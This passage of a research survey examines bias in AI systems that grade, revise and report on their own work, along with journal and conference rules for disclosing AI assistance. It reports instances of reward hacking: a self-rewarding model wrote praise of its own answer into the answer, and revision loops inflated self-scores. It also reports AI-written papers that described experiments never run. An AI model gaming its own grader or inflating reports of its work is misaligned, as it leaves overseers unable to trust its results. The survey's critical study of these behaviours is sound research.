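- The evaluator chooses which transcripts to examine, and from the full set. If the developer's own search selects them, the review inherits whatever that search missed.
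- The evaluator's pay and future access do not depend on a favourable conclusion. Access is the harder of the two to guarantee, because a developer can simply decline to renew it.
- The evaluator discloses which models helped with its own work.

The last condition matters because an outside organisation can also end up using a model to grade itself. An evaluator with a million Claude transcripts will probably need a model to read them, and Claude may be the most convenient choice, especially if the evaluator works on Anthropic's own systems. The evaluator would then be independent of Anthropic but could still miss misconduct that Claude fails to recognise. It should give a random sample of the same transcripts, including some that Claude judged harmless, to human reviewers and an unrelated model, and publish how often each found misconduct that Claude had missed.

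## AI systems that run, grade and revise their own research

In the studies described so far, the grade comes at the end and cannot change the answers. In some systems, a model writes a draft, scores it, and rewrites it to get a higher score. A biased grader then distorts the work as well as its score, because each revision moves towards whatever that grader rewards.

### Drafting, scoring and revising

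The smallest loop needs only one model. The model answers a question, lists the faults in its answer, and uses the list to write a new version. It then scores the new version and keeps it only if the score has gone up.

In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) ran this loop for up to ten rounds with six models, including GPT-4 and Gemini. The main task was translating sentences into English from Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo. A perfect translation scored 0, and the model deducted 1 point for each minor error and 5 for each major one, to a minimum of −25. They measured bias as the model's score minus an independent score.

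A graduate student marked samples of the Yoruba translations from before the first revision and after the tenth. Over those ten rounds, GPT-4's bias grew from 8.1 to 14.6 points, Gemini's from 9.6 to 17.6, and GPT-3.5's from 19.6 to 21.9. The translations had not measurably improved, although they scored higher for fluency on an automatic measure. GPT-4 translated a sentence about mice that used to have diabetes as one about rats that had developed it. After two revisions, GPT-4 gave its translation a perfect 0, while the human score was still −11.

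This measure of bias includes ordinary leniency and poor judgement. GPT-3.5 overrated its Yoruba translations by almost 20 points before revising anything, probably because it could not spot the errors. A further test suggests that style matters too. GPT-4 and Gemini scored another system's translations too low, but their scores rose relative to the independent score after they paraphrased the translations. The largest Llama 2 model's bias levelled off after the fifth round, while that of the two smaller models kept growing.

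Choosing the highest-scoring version inflates the score even when the grader has no preference for its own work. Xu, Zhu and colleagues had models write several translations and pick the best by their own scores. The smallest Llama 2's bias rose from 8.8 points with one translation to 20.9 with 32. They interpret this as growing self-bias, but some of the increase would occur with any imperfect grader. Suppose all 32 translations are equally good and the grader's errors are random, with a standard deviation of 3 points. The winner will be the translation whose score was raised most by error, and that score will be about 6 points too high on average. An unrelated grader's score will also be inflated if the same grader both picks the version and supplies the reported score.

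### A model that sets its own training reward

A revision loop changes only the draft. If the model's scores also serve as its training reward, they change the model.

In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) tried this in October with Qwen3.5-2B, a small chat model from Alibaba. The 2,400 training prompts were mostly about the model itself, including questions about its feelings. The model wrote 16 answers to each prompt and gave each one a reward from 0 to 9, without any criteria. The training method, GRPO, makes answers more likely if their reward is above the average of the 16. The model was rewarded for the rating itself only if it gave a valid number, so the training did not directly encourage high ratings.

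Zhong ran the training 60 times with different random seeds. In half of the runs, the prompt for the reward included a statement that the model was in training and could shape itself. In the other half, it contained only the question of what reward the answer should get. The 60 resulting models all differed somewhat. Some produced claims of having feelings, one became a "Party loyalist", and another produced hyphenated nonsense. One learned to include praise for its answer in the answer itself, describing it as a well-structured draft worth 10 out of 10.

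Zhong describes the work as mostly a "toy project" and did not test most of the design choices separately. Many of the trained models answered yes to almost any question, so their claims to have feelings mean little. The experiment illustrates how a very small model can drift without an external standard, but it provides little evidence of how often a larger model would.

### How the AI Scientist writes and reviews a paper

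*The AI Scientist* (2024) introduced a system that wrote complete machine-learning papers and reviewed them. The first version needed starting code written by people, but *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) removed that requirement. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes both versions.

1. OpenAI's o3 proposes research ideas and refines them after searching databases of earlier papers.
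2. Claude Sonnet 4 plans an experiment and writes the code. The system runs it and saves the error message if it crashes.
3. GPT-4o checks the plots, o3 criticises the code, and GPT-4o helps to choose which experiments to develop. The work passes through four stages: a prototype, tuning, the main experiments, and tests that remove one component at a time to see what it contributes.
4. A reasoning model such as OpenAI's o1 writes the paper, and GPT-4o checks the figures against their captions.
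5. OpenAI's o4-mini writes five reviews of the paper. A model then plays the part of a senior reviewer and combines them into a decision to accept or reject.

The system uses a different model for almost every job, but all except Claude come from OpenAI. When o1 writes the paper, the reviewer is another model from the same company.

Yamada and colleagues tested the reviewer on human-written papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference that publishes its decisions. One set had 1,000 papers from 2017 to 2024, and the other had papers from 2025, after the model's training data ended. They compared the results with an experiment at another conference, NeurIPS, in which two committees independently reviewed the same papers.

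On the 2025 papers, the AI reviewer and the human committees both had a balanced accuracy of 66%. Balanced accuracy is the average of how often a reviewer accepts papers that were good enough for the conference and how often it rejects papers that were not. The AI reviewer and the committees made opposite mistakes, even though their averages were equal.

| Reviewer | Rejected papers it would accept | Accepted papers it would reject |
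|---|---|---|
| Second human committee, NeurIPS 2021 | 17% | 52% |
| AI reviewer, papers from 2017 to 2024 | 45% | 17% |
| AI reviewer, papers from 2025 | 52% | 17% |

Suppose a system writes 100 papers and 20 deserve acceptance. At its 2025 error rates, the AI reviewer would accept about 17 good papers and 42 weak ones. A human committee would accept about 10 good papers and 14 weak ones. The AI reviewer misses fewer good papers, but most of the papers it accepts are weak, so its approval is poor evidence that a paper is good.

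The validation also doesn't show how the reviewer scores AI-written papers, because people wrote all the papers in it. Yamada and colleagues still rely on this reviewer for their finding that newer models produce better papers. Equal leniency towards every model would not create this trend, but newer models could score higher partly because they write more in a style the reviewer favours.

A built-in reviewer can also be too harsh. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025), an independent test of the first version, found that the system's reviewer rejected all seven of the system's own papers and nine of ten human-written papers, including at least four that human reviewers had accepted. Seventeen papers are too few for a reliable error rate, but these results are hard to explain by self-preference.

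Human reviewers provided more convincing evidence about the system's papers. The developers submitted three papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, with the organisers' consent. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers came from AI systems, but not which ones. One of the three received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average acceptance threshold, and the other two scored below it. The developers withdrew the successful paper, as they had planned.

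The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, so the bar was fairly low. The developers had also picked the most promising outputs at each stage, so one success in three does not show how often the system would succeed without that selection. Their own researchers judged that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference.

### Whether AI reviewers favour AI-written papers

In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared 100 human-written ICLR submissions with papers that DeepSeek models wrote on the same topics. They have since updated the study with reviewer models from 2026. On a ten-point scale, GPT-5.5 scored the AI-written papers 0.33 points higher than the human-written ones, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored them 0.17 higher and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.14 higher. A preference for papers from the reviewer's own model family does not explain this well, since the DeepSeek reviewer's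 gap was only about half as large as GPT-5.5's.

The AI-written papers reported experiments that never took place. To save money, the researchers had the model predict the results, and they capped the predicted improvements at those in the matching human paper. The reviewers therefore gave higher scores to papers with invented results, though a human reading only the finished paper might also have missed that they were invented.

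To check whether the AI-written papers were better, people compared 15 pairs of human and AI papers without knowing who had written which. Of their 30 verdicts, 17 (57%) favored the human paper, 10 (33%) favored the AI paper and three were ties, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers had also chosen the pairs in which the AI paper had the largest lead in the AI reviewers' scores, where a reviewer's errors are likely to be unusually large. People did not share the AI reviewers' clear preference in those pairs, but the check cannot show how much of the average gap is bias. Style probably accounts for some of the gap. When a model reworded 40% of the text in human papers while keeping the content, their average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94.

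*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) examined more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from three conferences, using word frequencies to identify text that a model had helped to write. At ICLR, AI-assisted papers scored an average of 4.15 in human reviews and 4.78 in AI-assisted ones, a difference of 0.63 points. For other papers the difference was 0.25 points, so AI-assisted reviews seemed to give AI-assisted papers an extra 0.38 points.

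Comparing reviews of the same paper removed most of this effect. Among 10,945 papers with both kinds of review, the effect was 0.10 points and not quite significant. The researchers then sorted the papers into four quality groups using one human review of each, and found no significant effect in any group when they compared the remaining reviews. AI-assisted reviews gave higher scores to weak papers in general, and AI-assisted papers were more often weak.

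This makes general leniency the more likely explanation, but it does not rule out favouritism. The four groups had only 29 to 173 AI-assisted papers each, and in a regression that compared different papers, those of middling quality still received about 0.5 extra points.

Sharma and colleagues also had GPT-4o write reviews without human help, and it gave almost every paper a 6 or a 7. Such a narrow range can look like favouritism towards AI-assisted papers, because human reviewers gave those papers an average of 4.15 and the other papers 5.12. A reviewer that gave every paper 6.5 would exceed the human average by 2.35 points for the AI-assisted papers but only 1.38 for the others, which looks like a bonus of almost a point. The researchers measured a gap of 0.63 points for ICLR 2025 papers, and it disappeared when they looked only at accepted papers.

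Agents4Science, an online conference in October 2025, used AI systems as both lead authors and reviewers. Three AI reviewers scored the 253 complete papers from 1 to 6, according to the organisers' report, *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025). A human expert then reviewed each of the 79 papers that averaged at least 4, without seeing the AI reviews. The organisers accepted 48.

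| AI reviewer | Average score, 253 papers | Average distance from the human score, 79 papers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.30 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.0 | 1.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.23 | 2.73 |

The reviewers' scores had an average correlation of 0.48, so they partly agreed on which papers were better, though they differed widely in strictness. Gemini called one paper "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless", while the human reviewer suspected that it reported only positive results. Also, 56% of the papers cited at least one reference that an automatic search failed to find.

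The conference is weak evidence on favouritism, because Bianchi and colleagues do not compare the scores each AI reviewer gave to papers written with its own model family and to papers written with others. GPT models helped write 62.5% of the accepted papers, yet GPT-5 was the strictest reviewer. People also saw only the papers that the AI reviewers had rated highly, so nobody knows how many good papers the AI reviewers rejected.

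There is stronger evidence that AI reviewers overrate weak papers than that they favour AI authors as such. When a system grades its own papers, both biases raise the scores in much the same way, because the papers are written by AI and many of them are weak.

### Where self-critique finds real errors

AI reviewers do find real faults. At Agents4Science, one noticed that a paper gave the same statistic as 0.0148 in its text and 0.005 in a table. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. They rated GPT-5.2's review at least as good as the best human review in 48.6% of comparisons, and at least as good as the worst in 73.4%. The AI reviewers also made some incorrect criticisms.

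A model can also criticise its own work usefully, especially when an outside check can confirm the fault. In one task in the paper *Pride and Prejudice*, models had to write a text containing about 30 given concepts, and a script checked whether any were missing. Using only its own feedback, GPT-3.5 raised its share of complete texts from about 2% to 20% by the fifth round, though its own ratings showed much faster improvement. Translation also improved when the feedback came from a separate program that could see the correct answer. In one example, the program marked the errors without correcting them, and GPT-4 then corrected its translation to say that the mice had recovered from diabetes. Crash reports and unit tests provide similar outside feedback when a model repairs code.

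Revision can also improve whole papers. Vats, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *AppliedScientist*, took 25 rejected and 5 borderline ICLR papers and had an AI system revise each one five times. The system could rewrite the text, change the code and run new experiments. The original human reviews guided the first revision, and an AI reviewer guided the rest. The system resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in execution, such as missing comparisons or unclear writing, but only 2 of 18 criticisms of a paper's novelty or importance.

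When a criticism disappears from the next review, though, the author may not have fixed the fault. Li, Gu and colleagues checked 174 criticisms that AI reviewers had made of an original paper but did not repeat for the revised one. The revisions had dealt with only 81 of the faults (47%), and the rest were still there.

### Separating revision from the reported score

These findings suggest that a system can be allowed to criticise its own drafts to revise them, but a separate grader should produce the score that the team reports.

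The study by Vats and colleagues is the best test of this rule so far. The AI reviewer that guided the revisions raised its average score from 5.37 for the originals to 6.53 for each paper's best revision, a gain of 1.16 points. The outside Stanford Reviewer, whose comments never reached the system, raised its average from 5.50 to 6.15, a gain of 0.65. The papers probably improved, but by less than the guiding reviewer's scores suggest, assuming the two reviewers' scales are roughly comparable.

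Even the outside reviewer's figure may be too high, because it also uses each paper's best revision. If a reviewer's scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.4, the best of five revisions will score almost 0.5 points too high on average, even if all five are only as good as the original. But the outside reviewer generally gave later revisions higher scores, so luck probably does not explain the whole gain.

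The same study found that guided revision worked better than having the system revise its own papers with one fixed prompt. But the outside reviewer never scored the self-revised papers, so the comparison relies entirely on scores from the AI reviewer that guided the other revisions. That reviewer may favor papers that follow its advice.

A separate AI reviewer is not always independent enough. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) found that AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. Cosmetic rewriting by a model, at about 25 cents a paper, raised the AI scores without improving the science. An outside AI reviewer could therefore confirm an improvement that is mostly in presentation. In *Prompt-to-Paper* (2026), for example, three outside models broadly agreed with a system's built-in grader about the quality of five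 bioinformatics papers the system had written, but no human scores confirmed their verdicts.

The first half of the rule also needs a limit, because revising to please a reviewer can make a paper worse. Li, Gu and colleagues matched papers about the risks or failures of AI with papers that proposed new methods and had the same human scores. AI reviewers scored the first group 0.31 to 0.48 points lower. A system that revises its papers to raise such scores could therefore learn to play down its own negative results.

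A team can let the system criticise its drafts and choose a final version, then freeze that version. Human experts, or at least a grader that played no part in the revisions, should score it alongside the original draft without knowing which is which. If the team sends the paper back for more work because of that score, the grader has influenced the revisions, and the next version needs a new grader.

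## Disclosing AI assistance in an evaluation study

Readers can rarely tell from a finished paper which model wrote the questions, graded the answers or drafted the abstract, so they depend on the authors to tell them. Most conferences and journals now have rules about this, but many of those rules grew out of worries about who wrote the text. Readers of an evaluation study first need to know who graded the answers.

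In most fields, the AI assistant has no connection with the result. A chemist's findings about polymers, for example, don't depend on which company built the model that tidied up a paragraph. In an evaluation study, however, the assistant may be one of the models being evaluated or related to one, which is more like a drug trial in which an employee of the manufacturer reads the scans. A sentence such as "we used an AI assistant" omits whether the assistant is related to a model in the study, which is the most important fact to disclose.

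### Seven kinds of assistance

A model that corrects commas and a model that decides who won need very different disclosures. The table separates the common uses.

| Use | How it could affect the study | What to disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Language editing | May strengthen or weaken a claim by accident | The model's name, in one sentence |
| Drafting | Influences which results the reader sees first | The model, the sections it drafted, and who checked them against the results |
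| Code | May choose the grader or drop failed runs | The model, the scripts it wrote, and who read them |
| Writing test items | May favour the model that wrote them, and errors in its key become correct answers | The model and version, the prompts, and how many items people checked |
| Labelling data | Passes the model's errors into the reference labels | The same, plus its agreement with people on a sample |
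| Grading | Changes the scores directly | The model, exact version, settings, full prompt, lineage, and its error rates on a human-labelled sample |
| Statistical analysis | May influence exclusions and the choice of test | The model, whether it saw the subject models' names, and which decisions came before the results |

Editing is hard to separate from drafting. A model asked to make a paragraph clearer can turn "A may be slightly better than B" into "A outperforms B". As a practical test, authors should treat the help as drafting if the model added, removed or changed a claim, a number or a qualification. Help with code also varies in how much it can affect a study, since a script that colours a chart can do far less damage than one that decides which runs count as failures.

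### What conferences and journals require

The machine-learning conference ICLR has one of the most detailed disclosure rules. Its *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* requires authors to disclose AI use in tasks such as generating synthetic data, designing experiments, implementing methods, cleaning data and interpreting results. It only recommends disclosure for tasks such as drafting, editing, making figures and writing code. ICLR's sample statement also has authors list the tasks in the first group for which they did not use AI, so readers don't have to guess whether AI was used for a task that isn't mentioned.

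Neither list mentions grading or labelling, so one team might reasonably report a model grader under "implement methods", while another might decide that no category covers it. Model-written test questions are also hard to classify, because they resemble both synthetic data, which is on the compulsory list, and survey or interview questions, which are on the recommended one.

The NeurIPS rule leaves a different gap. Authors must describe a model's part in their method if it is an important, original or non-standard component. A model that produces the main scores is plainly important, so the rule covers it. The rule is less clear when a model only filtered the questions or settled ties, though both uses can also favour one side. Almost half of the 2025 papers on text generation used a model grader, so an author could argue that these uses are now standard and need no description.

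The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which runs many computing conferences, changed its rule on disclosing AI use in 2026. *Policies on Generative AI, LLMs, and Related Tools*, from the computing education conference SIGCSE TS, quotes the new text. Authors must describe AI used for research in detail in the methods section, including its use in creating data, coding, analysis, testing and validating results. They no longer have to disclose AI help with writing.

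This division suits evaluation studies fairly well, because researchers report the grader where a careful reader will look for it. In the original version of the running example, the team would have to report that a model related to A did the grading, but not that A wrote the abstract announcing A's win. Individual conferences can require more. FAccT, ACM's conference on fairness and accountability, banned model-generated text in 2026. *Preparing for FAccT 2027* (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026) explains that the conference will now allow such text, but authors must disclose substantive uses, including generating ideas.

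Under the Association for Computational Linguistics' *ACL Policy on Publication Ethics* (Cahill, Derczynski and Jaidka, 2024), authors who keep using an evaluation measure with known flaws, without acknowledging its limitations, may breach scientific integrity. The clause doesn't mention model graders, but it could apply to self-grading. After three years of published evidence on self-preference, a team that lets a subject model grade itself without disclosing it would struggle to argue that the flaw was unknown.

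The table compares these rules with those of ICML, another large machine-learning conference; STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science; and the *American Journal of Political Science* (AJPS). The AJPS editors published their current rule in *Update to the AJPS AI Policy for Authors* (Reiter and Berinsky, 2026). Desk rejection means that the organisers turn a paper down without a full review.

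| Venue | What to disclose, and where | Exempt | AI as author | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2027 | Listed research tasks, in a compulsory section and on the submission form | Nothing outright, but drafting, editing and coding are only on the recommended list | Not addressed in the AI policy | Possible desk rejection for falsehood, plagiarism or misrepresentation |
| ICML 2026 | Nothing compulsory, though ICML encourages authors to explain notable uses in their methods | In effect, everything | No | Desk rejection for hidden text meant to manipulate an AI reviewer |
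| NeurIPS 2026 | Important, original or non-standard uses, in the experimental setup | Spelling, grammar, editing, basic coding help | No | For ethics violations, up to loss of publication |
| ACL conferences | Generated text and ideas, in the acknowledgements | Proofreading and predictive typing | No | Public correction or, rarely, retraction |
| ACM | Research uses, in detail, in the methods | Help with writing | No, according to FAccT | Rejection or retraction if the content has integrity problems |
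| STOC 2027 | Substantive uses, in the paper | Minor copy-editing and clearer wording of the authors' own text | No | Withdrawal if the authors submit no video |
| AJPS | Every use, in the text or footnotes and on a questionnaire | Nothing | Not addressed | None stated |

Most of the penalties apply more clearly to bad content than to missing disclosure. An ICLR author who hides a model's help risks most if the model also invented something. A grader from the same family as the model being evaluated returns plausible scores without needing to invent anything, so readers won't see a fake reference or a nonsensical sentence that might prompt an investigation.

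STOC is experimenting with a check that relies less on authors' honesty. It requires a 20- to 30-minute video in which a human author explains the work on camera, and reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. The video shows whether the authors understand their proof. An evaluation team could understand its study and still have used a biased grader, so the equivalent evidence for its readers is the grading log.

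Medical journals mostly follow the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors. In May 2023 the committee began asking authors to describe in both the cover letter and the submitted work how they used AI. Since January 2024 it has directed them to describe writing help in the acknowledgements section, and AI used for data collection, analysis or figures in the methods section. Neither this committee nor the Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals on misconduct, accepts a chatbot as an author.

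The preprint archive arXiv has also asked authors since 2023 to report significant use of text-generating tools. Its more recent measures address the large number of papers it receives. According to *ACM's New AI Policy Is Almost Right* (2026), a blog post by a general co-chair of the recommender-systems conference RecSys 2027, arXiv now accepts computer-science review articles and position papers only after they have passed peer review. A headline on the news aggregator Feedbagel's page *ICML Addresses AI Challenges to Peer Review Integrity and LLM Policy Violations* reports a one-year ban for authors who post unchecked AI-generated content.

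### Checklists that ask for more

An evaluation study needs to report at least the grader's identity, its version, its prompts and how people checked it. ICLR's sample statement covers only the checks, for example that two authors tested the generated code. It refers to "generative AI tools" without a space for their names.

The political science journal goes further than any of the conferences in the table. Reiter and Berinsky require the name, provider and version of each tool, and they reject generic labels such as "ChatGPT". If authors don't know the exact version, they must give the approximate dates of use. Authors must also state what each tool was used for and who reviewed its output. Reiter and Berinsky don't require the prompt, which is a serious gap for a grader because a change in the marking instructions can change the scores.

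Two research guidelines also include prompts among the details to report. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) is for medical research. Its 19 main items cover the model's version and settings, the development of the prompts, and the qualifications and agreement of the people who assess the outputs. When a model assesses the outputs, a team should report the same information about that model.

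*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) treats using a model as a grader as a separate type of study. It recommends that researchers declare each model's role, report versions and configurations, publish prompts and interaction logs, and have people validate outputs. A team outside software engineering could adopt these items almost unchanged and add one about the models' lineage.

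Authors who submit to ACL conferences through ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing service, fill in a Responsible NLP Checklist on their data, annotation and evaluation setup. They also report how much AI help they had with writing and coding, according to a guide from the University of Göttingen. According to ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025), a misleading answer can lead to desk rejection, and accepted papers now include the completed checklist as an appendix. Publishing the checklist gives authors more reason to be accurate, since anyone can compare it with the methods section.

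NeurIPS requires authors to list outside support from the past 36 months in the final version of an accepted paper, explicitly including labelling, evaluation and cloud computing. Free credits from the developer of a subject model seem to belong on that list. But the statement is due only after acceptance, so the reviewers decide without it. A team can mention the credits in the submission's methods section, as long as the wording does not reveal who the authors are.

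### How many authors comply

The largest study of compliance suggests that very few authors declare their use of AI. In *Academic journals' AI policies fail to curb the surge in AI-assisted academic writing*, He and Bu (2025) examined 5,114 journals and 5.2 million papers. About 70% of the journals had adopted a policy, usually one that required disclosure, but AI-assisted writing had grown about as much in those journals as in the rest. He and Bu also searched the full text of 75,000 papers published since 2023 and found an explicit declaration in only 76.

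The 76 declarations amount to 0.1% of the 75,000 papers, but the compliance rate is higher because many of the papers had nothing to declare. If a fifth of them had used AI, 15,000 might have needed a declaration, and 76 is about 0.5% of those. Some of the 15,000 would have used AI only to polish their language, which many journals exempt. Even with generous allowances for papers that didn't use AI or were exempt, the rate stays very low.

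Errors in detection can distort such figures in either direction. Methods based on word frequencies estimate how much AI-written text a large group of papers contains, but they can't reliably identify which papers contain it. Detectors that judge single papers wrongly flag some that contain none. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 papers contain AI-written text and all 100 declare it. A detector that catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 2% of the other 900 will flag 108 papers. The 18 wrongly flagged papers have no declaration, so a study would report that 17% of AI users broke the disclosure rule when all of them had followed it. A detector that misses lightly edited text would make the reported share too low, since authors who disguise AI text are probably less likely to declare it.

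William Kretschmer, a computer scientist, served on the programme committee of the algorithms conference SODA 2027, which required authors to disclose AI use. In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) calls the rule so vague and full of loopholes that it is "effectively useless". Of the 42 papers in Kretschmer's pile, at least 12 were poor and relied heavily on AI; six were obvious and six were harder to spot. One of the harder-to-spot papers got good scores from experts who had read its polished opening pages and missed that the later proofs had no substance.

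Another team admitted in its reply to the reviewers that a model had written its whole submission and that the team had never read it. Authors who broke the disclosure rule rarely faced consequences, and only a few of the honest ones gave enough detail to be useful. This is one reviewer's judgement of 42 papers, so it can't establish a rate for the conference, but it does show that a compulsory rule can produce disclosures that help nobody.

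Conferences sometimes punish people for breaking AI rules. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports that the organisers rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because 398 reviewers attached to those papers had broken rules on using language models in their reviews. Those reviewers had explicitly agreed to the rules beforehand. The case concerns reviewing, so it provides little evidence about undeclared help with papers, but it does show that explicit agreement to rules does not ensure that people follow them.

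Enforcement of disclosure rules against authors tends to start with visible problems in a paper. ICLR responded to complaints about its 2026 submissions by restating that authors must disclose their use of language models and take responsibility for the results. According to *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows*, the organisers could desk-reject papers with extensive undisclosed use, especially where it had led to false claims or invented references. The number of submissions makes more thorough enforcement difficult. STOC's organisers put ICLR's submissions for 2027 at 60,000, up from 20,000 a year earlier.

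These compliance figures all concern text, because detectors can examine only text. They don't measure how often teams fail to name their grader or state its relation to a subject model. The nearest evidence is the survey finding that only 16% of the text-generation papers from 2025 explicitly checked a grader against human verdicts. Teams that omit this check may well also omit the details a reader would need to repeat the grading.

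### The dispute over disclosure

*ACM's New AI Policy Is Almost Right* makes the most thorough case against general declarations of AI use. It argues that a sentence like "We used ChatGPT to improve the writing" is nearly worthless, since the model might have removed some typos or rewritten every line and invented a citation. Authors may not know where AI was involved, because code editors, spreadsheets, search engines and translation tools can all contain it. The paper predicts that in ten years, declaring that AI wrote some code will seem as odd as declaring the use of a spell checker.

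One proposal is to replace declarations of AI use with a record of how the research was done. An automated research system may use AI at every step, in which case "AI was used" is about as informative as "software was used". The record would include prompts, system settings, code history, the datasets and baselines considered, failed runs and discarded results, all in a form that other people can inspect.

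The argument is convincing for code, where readers can run the tests and needn't care who wrote the first draft. It is weaker for grading, because readers can't test an essay's grade in the same way. They need to know who or what assigned the grade to interpret it. The author accepts that the origin of synthetic data "matters", and the same principle should apply to grades. A complete log also doesn't replace a short statement in the paper, because few readers will open a file with thousands of grading calls without knowing what to look for.

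Kretschmer argues that disclosure should be compulsory and detailed, and that authors should treat it as part of the research instead of an extra chore. Kretschmer's own disclosure names the model, GPT-5.6 Sol, lists four tasks it was used for, including finding legal precedents and helping with the bibliography, and states that a human wrote all the text. The ACM post ends by disclosing that an AI wrote most of it in about an hour, from a long prompt and several attached documents. The post makes clear how much the AI did but doesn't name the model.

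Feige (2026) proposes a compromise for theoretical computer science, in which researchers may use any tools but must report how much AI contributed. That measure is sensible for deciding who deserves credit for a proof, but it would mislead readers of an evaluation study. Writing a single grading script might be 1% of the work and drafting the paper 60%, yet a model could do more harm to the result by writing the script.

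Detailed disclosure takes time, although much less if the team saved its configuration and logs during the study. A bigger problem may be that readers penalize authors who disclose. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which people trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI. The experiments covered several kinds of work, and reviewers of technical papers, who often use the same tools, may be more forgiving. But if the effect applies to them even partly, an author who discloses is at a disadvantage to one who stays silent.

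Requiring a section in every paper reduces that disadvantage, because authors can no longer stay silent without breaking a rule. STOC's organisers suggest an "AI methodology" paragraph in all papers, even those that used no AI. A dishonest author can still write "none", but that is a false statement, which is easier to punish than an omission if the truth comes out.

Disclosing a bias does not remove it. If the team in the original example had written that a model related to A graded every answer, readers would have known to distrust A's 55% win rate, but not whether to subtract 2 points, 10, or none. The disclosure is much more useful when it also reports how often the grader was wrong, which is why the human check belongs in it.

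### A model statement for the running example

A vague statement for the study might read, "AI tools assisted with parts of this work. The authors reviewed all output and take full responsibility for it." The team could print this after either the original study or the repaired one, so readers learn nothing about the result from it.

Even official examples of disclosure have sometimes been vague. An earlier version of ACM's authorship policy included a sample sentence saying that ChatGPT had generated "text, tables, graphs, code, data, citations, etc." Readers couldn't tell from that sentence whether ChatGPT had reformatted one table or invented a dataset.

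The following statement describes the repaired study, with invented models, versions and figures. It also adds a new detail, the team's use of a coding assistant from A's family, to show how to report an awkward fact.

> Model A (version 4.2, released 3 September 2026) and model B (version 2.0, released 18 August 2026) each answered 400 questions in separate sessions, without memory or internet access. Three of us wrote the questions and the rubric without AI help. Model C (version 7.1, released 1 September 2026) compared each pair of answers in both orders, without the models' names. C comes from a third developer and has no known relation to A or B, but none of the three developers publishes its full training data. The supplement contains the grading prompt, the settings and all 800 replies. Two people regraded 100 random pairs without seeing C's verdicts and settled their differences by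 discussion. They disagreed with C on 15 pairs. C had favoured A in 8 of these and B in 7, so we estimate its lean towards A at 1 point, with a 95% interval from −6.6 to 8.6. After we had chosen C, a coding assistant from A's family (version 4.1) wrote the script that sends the answers to C. One author read the script and confirmed in the log that C handled all 800 calls. Another author wrote the analysis script without AI help and ran it before matching the code names to the models. We wrote the paper. C corrected the grammar of the final draft, and one author checked that no claim or number had changed. C's developer gave us free credits for the grading. We received no support from the developers of A or B.

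The disclosure takes about 250 words and gives a critical reader several possible objections. The interval for C's bias is too wide to rule out 5 points in A's favour. A model related to A wrote some of the software, although the log shows that it didn't change the grader. C's developer paid for the grading, which would matter if that company also sold a competitor to A or B. Readers can check the first two points in the supplement.

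Whichever venue it chooses, the team should put the paragraphs on grading and regrading in the methods section and repeat the main facts in any required AI section. An acknowledgement on the last page is fine for the grammar correction, but readers who want to know where a win rate came from won't look there. If a model related to A has already graded the answers and the team can't repeat the grading, it should state the relationship beside the win rate, including in the abstract.
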